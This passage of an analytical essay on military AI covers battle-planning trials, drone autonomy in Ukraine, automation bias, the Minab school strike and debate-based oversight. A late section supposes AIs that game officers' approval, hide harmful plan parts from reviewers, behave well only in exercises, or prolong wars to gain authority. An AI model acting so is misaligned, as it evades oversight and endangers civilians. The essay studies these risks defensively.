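For planning, the main evidence comes from the US Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments. The third took place in Las Vegas in September 2025. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied software, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce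 courses of action, 48 per cent of which were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best reached 97 per cent. If a team has to start again after each bad plan, people need about 40 minutes to produce a usable plan and the best tool needs about one.

The comparison favoured the machines in ways those numbers don't show. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). Most of the participants knew air operations but had to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. One had only two years' training. People forgot or misremembered parts of a briefing of about 20 pages, whereas the company behind the 97 per cent tool had reformatted all the briefing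 data so that its software could process it. The 97 per cent is also the best tool's score, while the 48 per cent is for the people as a group, and the best human team presumably scored higher than that.

Breaking Defense adds that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in making a plan that a force can carry out. If each step took people 19 minutes, all 13 would take just over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute would save about 7 per cent of that time. Software could also take over the other twelve steps, and Ohlund's team has divided the work into steps partly to make that possible. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations.

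In the second DASH experiment, earlier in 2025, software produced options faster than people could read them. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams of people alone. The U.S. Air Force added that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and were about as accurate as people. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each of 6,000 solutions would need 50 hours. In practice the software has to rank them and show the officer a handful, so the officer's choice depends heavily on the ranking.

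The Air Force planned more DASH experiments for 2026, but in October of that year *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) still began its discussion of AI planning with the 2025 Nellis experiment. The most striking trial of 2026 was in cyber warfare, where nothing has to travel. GPT-6.2 Astra's break-in took five hours in the British test, and twelve 30-second pauses for approval would have added only six minutes. Against a defender whose own AI could block access within seconds, the same pauses might have made the attack fail.

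### The radio link

In the war in Ukraine, the need for a link between pilot and drone has looked like a bigger problem than the delay that human control adds. Scharre (2024) observed after a visit, in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, that most of the drones there are useless without a connection to the pilot. Both sides jam so heavily that they lose drones at very high rates.

A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies the drone uses, and the drone must pick out its pilot's signal from that noise. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a drone that is ten kilometres from its pilot and one kilometre from an equally powerful jammer receives the jammer 100 times more strongly. Better antennas and frequent changes of frequency help, but the pilot's signal gets harder to pick out as the drone approaches the target, when steering matters most. Hills and trees can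 also cut the signal as the drone dives, even without jamming.

In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, reported that between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming was a major reason, but drones also fail because of bad parts, bad weather and pilots' mistakes.

Automatic final guidance lets a drone reach its target even if jamming cuts the pilot's link on the last stretch. As Grossman and Goldman (2026) explain in *From Data to Victory*, the pilot marks a target on the video and hands over control while the drone is still outside the jammer's range. The software stores the small patch of the image that shows the target, such as a tank. In each new frame until impact, it scores every patch by how likely it is to show the same tank and steers towards the best match. Expensive weapons have used this technique,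 called pixel lock, since the 1970s. Scharre watched a Ukrainian developer, whom he described as more or less a man in his garage, demonstrate a simple version that hit its target after the pilot let go of the controls.

The gain from autonomous guidance appears to be large. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that it raises drones' success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, a crew would need between one and two drones per hit instead of nearly seven. Nobody seems to have measured this in a controlled trial, and crews probably save their better drones for the attacks most likely to succeed, so the true gain may be smaller. Even half the estimated gain would matter more than most differences between drones.

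Much of what people describe as the military advantage of autonomy in Ukraine comes from autonomous steering, which begins after a person has chosen the target. A human-directed force can therefore have this advantage too. But the pilot loses the chance to call off the attack in the last few seconds, and the software may drift onto the wrong object if smoke hides the target.

How much a force loses by having a pilot choose the target depends on how far the jamming reaches. Suppose the pilot can recognise a tank on camera from one kilometre away. If jamming cuts the video link for the last 500 metres, the pilot can lock on before that, and the force loses almost nothing. If it cuts the link for the last five kilometres, the pilot never sees the tank, and the drone has to choose a target by itself or turn back.

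Both armies in Ukraine also control drones through a thin optical fibre that trails behind the aircraft, which keeps the pilot connected despite radio jamming. The spool adds weight and limits the drone's range, and the fibre can snag or break. For long-range attacks on fixed targets such as refineries, a person can enter the coordinates before launch. An automated force has a clear advantage against mobile targets far behind the front, where the fibre doesn't reach, radio is unreliable and coordinates go out of date.

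Such targets would be common in a war across the Pacific. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises the US military to assume that most of its future operations will have poor connectivity or none. If so, a force that needs a working link to attack would be unable to attack for much of the war.

Armies have been slower to automate the choice of target than many people expected. In September 2024 Scharre thought that Ukraine could be months away from drones that carried out attacks entirely on their own, and noted that one Ukrainian company said it had already used such a weapon in combat. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) still described the cheap drones reshaping the battlefields of Ukraine and the Middle East as semi-autonomous, and in the example that Grossman and Goldman chose in September 2026, the operator picks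 the target. Russia's V2U is the best-documented candidate for a drone that selects its own targets. So by late 2026 automatic steering was common, but automatic target selection seems to have been rare. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has much reason to announce a change, and the public might learn of one only when somebody takes apart a crashed drone.

### The crews

An attack with a single piloted drone in Ukraine occupies three to six people, according to CSIS. How serious a burden that is depends mainly on how many drones have to fly at once. If Ukraine flew 7 million drones a year, it would average about 19,000 a day. With crews of four each managing ten flights a day, it would need fewer than 8,000 people on duty, which a large army can supply. Launching all 19,000 in the same hour would require about 77,000 people, nearly all of them idle for the rest of the day.

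A human-directed force can keep up a steady stream of attacks fairly easily, but it struggles to launch many at once. An automated force can store its drones for months and release them together. Since air defences often fail when too many targets arrive at once, this may be its most valuable gain from needing fewer people. A human-directed force's crews are also harder to replace than its drones, and the enemy tries to find and kill them.

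People also find it hard to direct many things that move independently. Scharre points out that military squads have usually had between 7 and 14 members, and that most sports put no more than about a dozen players on the field. Armies handle larger numbers by organizing in levels, with each commander directing three to five units. If each person could direct five, a swarm of 1,000 drones would need 200 people at the bottom level, 40 above them, then eight, two and one, or 251 in all. A message that took two minutes at each level would take ten minutes to pass through all five.

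An AI could coordinate the thousand drones directly, with one person setting the goal. Scharre, writing before the latest models, thought that swarming across a whole battlefield was probably decades away, if it ever came. That estimate now looks cautious for the software, but it may be less so for the radios, because drones that coordinate with each other also need links, even if only short ones.

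CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* makes a similar case about headquarters. It proposes replacing large staffs, which still follow a model from Napoleon's time, with smaller ones that use AI agents, and says AI already cuts the time for some decisions from days to minutes. A smaller headquarters is also easier to hide and move, which matters against an enemy like China that plans to attack command networks.

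### Who needs to know what

As ScienceBlog describes RAND's argument, mission command survives even when machines think quickly and communication links are bad, because the real constraint is information, and more intelligence doesn't remove it. Front-line units and headquarters each know things the other doesn't, so RAND doesn't expect one AI at headquarters to direct every unit, or each swarm to fight its own battle. Burdette and colleagues therefore recommend that the US military look for ways to use AI that take advantage of mission command.

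A drone swarm might be ordered to destroy a bridge before an enemy column crosses it, then arrive to find that the bridge has already collapsed and the column is wading across a ford two kilometres to the south. Headquarters doesn't know about the ford, and the drones haven't been told that a ceasefire begins at six o'clock. Neither could work out the information the other has, however intelligent it was.

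Drones at the front and people at headquarters can share only as much as the link between them can carry. A thousand drones each sending video at four megabits per second produce four gigabits per second. If jamming leaves one megabit per second for the whole swarm, each drone can send about 125 characters of text per second, which is enough for "bridge down, column at ford" but not for video. A system at the front then has to decide what to report, and headquarters will not know what it left out.

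RAND's argument is weaker where links are good, because headquarters could then see nearly everything the drones see and might direct them better than they could direct themselves. Two states with advanced AI would attack each other's links, so the argument probably holds in a war between them. It supports dividing decisions between levels, but it doesn't show that a person has to make them at either level, because an AI general and an AI swarm would have the same difficulty with the ford and the ceasefire.

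A person seems most useful setting the mission, which gives them more influence over the battle than approving individual strikes and requires the link for less of the time. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, call human approval of every lethal strike an obvious but wrong answer, because by the time an AI asks about a particular strike, it is far too late in the process. That seems right when AI also does the planning, as in the earlier case of pilots approving attacks on an airfield that an AI agent had chosen. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, similarly expects the commander's intent to become decisive if AI pushes war beyond the speed of human thought.

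It is less certain that machines can follow intent as well as good subordinates do. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* notes that mission command in US Army doctrine has always depended on highly competent subordinates who share an ethos and a way of fighting. Copies of one program automatically share a way of fighting, but it is harder to check whether they share an ethos. In War on the Rocks in August 2026, a former commander of airmen at Fort Meade described practising with AI agents at home, failing at first and eventually learning to give them intent. The agents were "imperfect and occasionally strange", and the airmen had apparently been similar.

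The person who gives the orders doesn't have to be at the top. A general knows about a ceasefire, but a captain near the front may be the only one who knows that a farmhouse has become a field hospital. When a planned strike on a building takes an hour to prepare and approval adds one minute, a force has little reason not to ask a person each time. For air defence or a swarm, the order should probably come from the lowest level where someone has both local knowledge and a few minutes to think.

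An order to attack targets within an area can go out of date, so how long it lasts matters as much as the area it covers. If there is a 1 per cent chance each minute that civilians will enter the area, the chance is about 10 per cent over a ten-minute order and about 45 per cent over a one-hour order. An officer in contact with the weapons can give short orders and renew them. A swarm that is out of contact for an hour needs the longer order and has to recognise civilians by itself.

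## Can people control a military AI that is faster and more capable than they are?

A force that makes its weapons wait for a person's approval acts more slowly and depends on a working communications link. The benefit is that the person may refuse an attack for good reason. Formal control means that an attack can't go ahead until somebody approves it. Effective control means that this person would probably notice if the attack were a mistake, and would then refuse it. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made this distinction at a congressional hearing in September 2026, telling lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

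If targeting software proposes a strike on a building it labels a naval store, the officer who approves the strike needs time to investigate. They also need independent information, such as a recent photograph, because if the software's record is wrong, rereading it will probably mislead them too. They must be able to judge the proposal, which is easy enough for one building with a photograph but might be very hard for a whole campaign plan. And they need the authority to stop the attack and some confidence that using it won't end their career.

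Far fewer errors can get past both the software and the officer when they work from separate sources. If each misses one error in ten, about one in a hundred gets past both with separate sources, but as many as one in ten could if they both rely on the same out-of-date file.

A force could measure its effective control by slipping false targets into the queue, such as a hospital labelled as a barracks, and counting how many its officers reject. Airports already test their X-ray screeners this way, by inserting pictures of guns into scans of luggage. (An army would want to make sure that nobody could fire at the false targets.)

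### When approval becomes a formality

People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to stop checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to watch gauges during a simulated flight. Some had a computer that alerted them to problems, and the experimenters told them that the gauges were always right but the computer was not. Students with the computer caught 59 per cent of the problems it failed to report, while students without one caught 97 per cent of them. When the computer gave advice that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

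Those students had time, independent information and authority, and still made the mistakes. But they were novices with little at stake, and people sometimes become warier of algorithms when a decision matters more. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn ran a military version of the test with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after seeing advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew a lot.

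If soldiers behave the same way, a short course on AI could make an officer worse at checking it than no course would. But the participants were members of the public, and an officer who has seen a targeting program fail in exercises may be less easily impressed by AI.

Some evidence comes from a real war. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an intelligence officer who said they spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The magazine's sources put the program's error rate at about 10 per cent, and checking a target's sex would catch few such errors. The Israeli military disputed the account and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

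### Maven and the school at Minab

The largest known test of people approving AI-proposed attacks at speed is the American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The campaign relied on the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven works. It combines radar signals, intercepted communications and images from satellites and drones into one picture of the battlefield. It proposes which unit should attack a target, from which direction and with which weapon, and a commander can order the attack by clicking on a screen. Since late 2024 it has also included Anthropic's Claude, which helps list targets by type and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system can process damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

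American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Those rates don't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can review targets at once. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators had exceedingly short windows to check that a target was legitimate.

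On the first day, a missile hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so most public information comes from unnamed officials and people who know the intelligence system.

The building had reportedly once been part of a naval base. An American analyst noticed in 2019 that it had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times, reports that this tool was not connected to the official target database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, and the imagery they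 used was reportedly seven years old.

The platform on which the Pentagon develops its targets had built-in alerts that told users to verify old intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed such warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The military also has target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone used it. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut by 90 per cent the teams that help commanders avoid civilian casualties.

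AI's role is much less clear. Officials quoted by The New York Times thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and sources told Albergotti (2026) much the same in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Klare describes a preliminary assessment in which the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Both accounts could be true, because software that builds a target list from an out-of-date database will reproduce the database's mistakes.

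Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the strike on a school in Iran, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* reports that Claude does not directly create targets, though that may depend on whether ranking a list of targets counts as creating it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and did not know what role Claude had played. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei said the military's use of Claude had not broken the company's rules, because a human makes the final decision.

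That defence establishes only formal control, and effective control seems to have been missing at Minab. The officers had authority, and anyone can recognise a playground in a recent photograph. They also had time, or could have had it, because the United States chose when to start the war. If checking each of the first 1,000 targets against new imagery had taken two hours, fifty analysts working eight-hour days could have finished in five days. But the officers lacked the analyst's note from 2019, and the commanders apparently chose not to look for anything like it.

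Minab therefore suggests that people can use a faster system to produce a long list of targets without a matching increase in checking. It is only weak evidence that war has become too fast for people. Larry Lewis, who formerly advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that only copies existing tasks can make the same errors faster.

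More automation might also have prevented the strike on the Iranian school. Some targeting experts want software to check every target against public services such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Using AI this way seems sensible, provided that people don't ignore its warnings as they did earlier ones.

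### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

People chose the target at Minab, but with automatic weapons an error can become an attack in seconds. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre mentioned the standard example, the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

In March 2003 a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as a missile designed to home in on radars. The jet's friendly identification signal did not register. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had little information about other aircraft in the area. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight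 path changed.

About eleven days later, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready in case they were needed, but nobody ordered them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired by itself once the launchers were ready.

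The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also noted that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false.

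Because there were so few enemy missiles, the battery crews could have kept the launchers out of automatic mode until a neighbouring radar confirmed the threat. The Tornado's crew would probably have lived if the battery had held its fire a little longer. Waiting is easier to recommend in hindsight, because it might have killed the people in the battery if the contact had been a real missile.

A person with only one sensor can still doubt it if they know what a real attack should look like. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. He reasoned that a real American attack would use far more, and correctly treated the warning as a false alarm. The Patriot crews had less to reason from, because they had trained mainly to recognise threats in general and had learned little about which ones to expect from Iraq or how to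 spot a false alarm.

No government seems to have confirmed a comparable case from 2026, in which a weapon chose the wrong target by itself. This may be because armies rarely let weapons choose targets, or because they rarely admit mistakes.

### People also get it wrong

In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the aircraft was a fighter descending towards them. The ship's combat computer had correctly recorded that it was climbing, but under stress several crew members misread or misreported the data.

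*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof 2026) lists two later American strikes that killed civilians without the use of modern AI. In one of them, a 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan, at least 42 people died. The American commander there later said that the aircrew had radioed the building's coordinates to headquarters a minute before firing. Headquarters had those coordinates on a list of places not to attack, but nobody noticed the match, which a simple program would have found in well under a second.

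In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, after operators had followed a car for about eight hours. They had far more time to decide than a Patriot crew has, but they concluded early on that the driver was a terrorist and kept interpreting what they saw as support for that view.

Whether a person improves on the machine depends partly on which is more accurate. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, the Maven system correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, and fewer than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts correctly identified 84 per cent. If an analyst had always deferred to Maven, their accuracy would have fallen from 84 per cent to about 60. The software has presumably improved a good deal since then.

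If the AI becomes much better than the analyst at identifying targets, rejecting its proposals gets harder to justify. Suppose the AI proposes 1,000 targets and is wrong about 10 of them. An analyst who is right 84 per cent of the time checks each one independently and rejects every target that looks wrong. The analyst correctly rejects about 8 of the 10 mistakes but also rejects about 158 of the 990 good targets, so only about one rejection in twenty is justified.

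The analyst's commander will see these results and may well conclude that the analyst is the problem. Over the next few months the analyst learns to refuse less, and gradually loses effective control while still formally approving strikes. Yet the refusals could still be worthwhile, because a second look at a wrongly rejected missile launcher takes perhaps an hour, whereas the 8 mistakes might include a school. The sensible response to a refusal is usually another check, preferably with a different sensor. A force that counts every refusal as a lost strike will get rid of its best protection against rare disasters.

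### Judging a plan better than one's own

All the mistakes so far were easy to understand once somebody had the right facts. If a superintelligence proposed a plan, an officer might have all the facts, a week to study them and full authority to refuse, and still be unable to tell whether the plan was good.

Suppose that seizing a lightly defended port leads into a trap seven decisions later. A superintelligent planner would advise leaving the port alone, but that advice looks like a blunder to a staff that can see only six decisions ahead. If the staff overrule it, they walk into the trap. If they have learned to accept advice that looks like a blunder, they would also accept a real one.

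People can sometimes check work that they couldn't have produced, as when a mathematician follows somebody else's proof. The main proposal for controlling superhuman AI tries to extend this by having other AI systems help people evaluate plans. One system proposes a plan, another looks for flaws, and they argue until the disagreement is reduced to something a person can judge.

The critic might object that leaving the port gives up two weeks of fuel. The planner answers that the enemy has prepared to block the channel. When the critic says there is no sign of this, the planner points to two old freighters that the enemy has filled with concrete and moored upstream. Although the officer can't see seven decisions ahead, they can look at a photograph of the freighters.

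Evidence from small experiments is encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models read a story and argue for rival answers to a question about it. The human judges, who had not read the story, chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one.

But the experiment marked which of the debaters' quotations really came from the story, so the judges had a few facts that neither AI could fake. An officer who sees the photograph of the freighters only after an AI has processed it has no such guarantee. Quotations could also supply the information that the judges lacked, but a person facing a superintelligence may lack understanding, and it is less certain that any number of photographs would make up for that.

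The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a different objection in a discussion with Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed this approach. Christiano had argued that people whose AI is on their side might be able to compete with an AI that serves nobody, because their AI could copy whatever strategy worked. Dai replied that an AI which defers to human judgment inherits human mistakes. For example, people may fail to understand a good strategy and refuse to approve it, which would stop their AI from copying it. An opponent without that limit could exploit it.

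Christiano answered that the AI should follow what people would want after thinking the matter through with good help, which may differ from what they would say on the spot. People would presumably want their AI to gain an advantage by methods they don't understand, as long as it kept them informed and in charge. This partly answers the objection, but if a general ordered a halt, the AI might continue because it predicted that the general would, on reflection, want it to. Christiano thinks that staying in control is one of the things people want on reflection, so an AI that understood them well would normally obey. That still leaves a worrying possibility that a weapon would sometimes disobey an order to stop.

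For military purposes, a mixture looks safer, in which the AI has wide freedom over methods but obeys an order to stop exactly as given, however foolish the order seems. Dai's objection still applies, but how much it matters depends on how often people intervene. Suppose the AI's plans succeed 90 per cent of the time and a human staff's plans 60 per cent. If people can't tell the AI's good plans from its bad ones, and replace one in ten with their own, the success rate falls only to 87 per cent. If they replace half, it falls to 75 per cent.

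Those figures are for an enemy that doesn't react. An enemy that knew which kinds of plan the human staff distrust could set traps whose only escape looks to the staff like a blunder. Occasional refusals could then lead to a loss of much more than three points.

### Weapons that serve neither state

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI is trying to help the people who own it. A misaligned AI has other aims, which makes the usual way of calculating military strength unreliable. Lanchester's equations, like defence budgets, count a state's weapons as belonging to that state. If an AI commands 1,000 excellent drones and decides not to fight, those drones add nothing to the state's strength in that battle. If the AI turns them on the state, better drones will do it more damage.

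The failure could also affect both sides at once. If two states trained their AI by similar methods, or one stole the other's model, both systems could end up with similar unintended aims. Neither system would have much reason to care which state won. They might prefer a long war, because frightened governments would keep giving them more factories and authority, or each might stop obeying its own government. Either way, states that had spent years comparing their AI with the enemy's would find that they did not control their own.

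Misalignment can also be mundane and involve no hostile intention. An AI that learns from whether officers approve its targets may learn to write descriptions that officers approve instead of finding the right targets. Its approval rate would then be high even when its targets were wrong.

Human review is much weaker against an AI that is trying to get around it. The out-of-date entry at Minab was an accident, so any check against recent imagery had a good chance of exposing it. A misaligned planner that could predict what its reviewers would check could put the harmful part of a plan where they wouldn't look. Random inspections help because the AI can't predict which decisions people will examine. Suppose inspectors choose 5 per cent of all decisions at random and investigate them thoroughly enough to find anything wrong.

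| Harmful decisions the AI makes | Chance that inspectors catch at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

Inspections of this kind would probably expose an AI that cheats routinely, but would do little to expose one that behaves perfectly until a single decision matters enough to cheat on. Peacetime tests have the same weakness. An AI that could tell an exercise from a war would have good reason to behave in the exercise, and no exercise can safely give it a real chance to take over an army.

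The best public evidence on how well anyone can rule out misalignment today comes from a commercial setting. On 20 October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it based that judgement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

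This is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but it is a poor reason to arm their successors. A model that can't do much harm can't win a war either. As AI becomes good enough to plan campaigns and run swarms, its limited ability will no longer be a reason for confidence, and METR's review suggests that the other reasons are not yet strong enough to replace it. METR also had the company's cooperation, which a state trying to judge its enemy's AI would not have.

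Until the methods improve, a force can rely partly on limits that don't depend on the AI's good behaviour. A drone with an hour's fuel can't fight for a day, whatever its software does. Launchers could require a new code from a person every few hours, with the lock in separate hardware that the AI can't reprogram. People could keep most of the ammunition in stores that they open by hand. These limits all slow the force down, and a superintelligence might persuade somebody to open a store. But the person with the key only has to notice that the AI is requesting far more ammunition than its orders require, which is much easier than judging whether its plan is good.

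## Could automated forces start or widen a war that no one wants?

A war could also escalate out of control even if every weapon works as instructed. Suppose two states guard a disputed border with automated forces that respond to attacks under rules each government considers defensive. If the responses come faster than leaders can learn of them, a small incident could become a war before anyone has decided to fight one. People who worry about this call it a "flash war", after the flash crashes in which trading programs have sent share prices plunging within minutes.

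### A border incident

Both states might use the same four rules. The first is to shoot down any aircraft that comes more than a kilometre over the border. The second is to destroy any launcher that shoots down one of their drones. The third is to hit the base that launched any attack on a target on home soil. The fourth is to destroy every missile launcher within 100 kilometres of the border if the enemy hits a base. Suppose a navigation fault then takes an eastern drone two kilometres into the western state.

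| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The drone strays across the border |
| 1 | A western battery shoots it down |
| 4 | Eastern drones destroy the battery and kill three of its crew |
| 9 | Western missiles hit the eastern drone base |
| 12 | Eastern missiles start hitting western launchers all along the border |
| 15 | An aide tells the western president that a drone has strayed across the border |

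Each step responds to the one before it, and either government could have defended any of its rules in parliament. The danger comes from automatic replies that go further than the attack they answer. If both forces could shoot down intruders automatically but needed an officer's order to fire across the border, the automatic part of the incident would end after a minute with the loss of one drone.

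Suppose an exchange begins with an attack of ten weapons, replies come every three minutes, and leaders need half an hour to step in. If each reply is 25 per cent larger than the attack before it, the tenth reply, which comes at the half-hour mark, uses 93 weapons. If each is 20 per cent smaller, the tenth uses one. Replies can grow without any government ordering it. If a force sees all the damage it suffers but can confirm only 80 per cent of the damage it does, it must fire 25 per cent more for the two to appear equal.

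Distance slows the exchange. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour takes 40 minutes to reach a base 100 kilometres away, which leaves time for a phone call. Missiles take minutes and cyberattacks can take seconds, so a flash war seems most likely between forces that are already close to each other or inside each other's networks.

Leaders might also make the rules their automated forces follow more dangerous during a crisis. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) imagine governments that try to look tough in negotiations by tightening the red lines in their drone fleets' software. One violation sets off a counterattack that crosses a more serious red line, and leaders who want to reverse the process look weak to their own public. The scenario is a story about how humanity might die out, not evidence of how likely these events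 are, but its explanation of why leaders would choose such rules is plausible.

### What replaces the circuit breaker

On 6 May 2010, American shares lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes, partly because automated programs reacted to each other's sales. They regained most of it within about half an hour. According to the regulators' report, prices began to recover after an exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. Exchanges later cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices.

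The crash is good evidence that programs following sensible rules can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted. But markets also have buyers who step in when prices fall too far, because they expect to profit, and a border clash has few equivalents. Two states at war also have no authority above them that can pause both at once, as an exchange can pause all traders, and deaths can't be reversed the way trades can be cancelled.

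A state can still build a kind of circuit breaker into its own forces by limiting how many weapons they fire without human approval. Suppose the side that fired the first ten weapons has a limit of 20 an hour across the border. It can answer the enemy's first reply with only ten more, and then it must stop until a person approves more. The enemy replies once more and then has no further attack to answer. Interceptors fired at incoming weapons needn't count towards the limit, so the state can keep defending itself.

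This is one reason a safety rule can be worth having even if the other side rejects it. Breaking Defense reports that experts in a wargame run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution reached a similar conclusion about drones and uncrewed vessels. They thought the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols even if China refused to, or agreed and then ignored them. But an enemy who knew about the limit could plan an attack too large to answer with 20 weapons.

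### The RAND wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes the best-known wargame on this subject. Wong explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the players imagined a future in which China dominated its region, while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. Every side had AI and autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. Wong said the machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage".

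Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. This makes some sense, since a threat is more believable if the person making it would struggle to call it off, but it also makes an accident more likely. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

They call the report exploratory, and it draws on a single wargame. No real autonomous forces took part, so people had to decide how the imaginary machines behaved. The game can show how escalation might happen, but not how often it would. Three years later, for CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, players with at least ten years' experience in national security went through a simulated crisis, and the organisers randomly varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI. This is a stronger design, but it tests how people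 respond to a rival with AI, not how two automated forces would respond to each other.

### Language models in simulated crises

Other experiments let AI make the choices. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries for 14 turns. Most of the models escalated, and they did so suddenly and in no reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old.

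*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed later study. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, both models announced an intention, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for use in battle. When one side took a nuclear step, which could be as little as an alert, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions.

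The scoring explains much of this. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory in proportion to how much more violent it was, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore usually lose territory. In a real crisis, however, a leader who uses a nuclear weapon may lose a capital city in retaliation.

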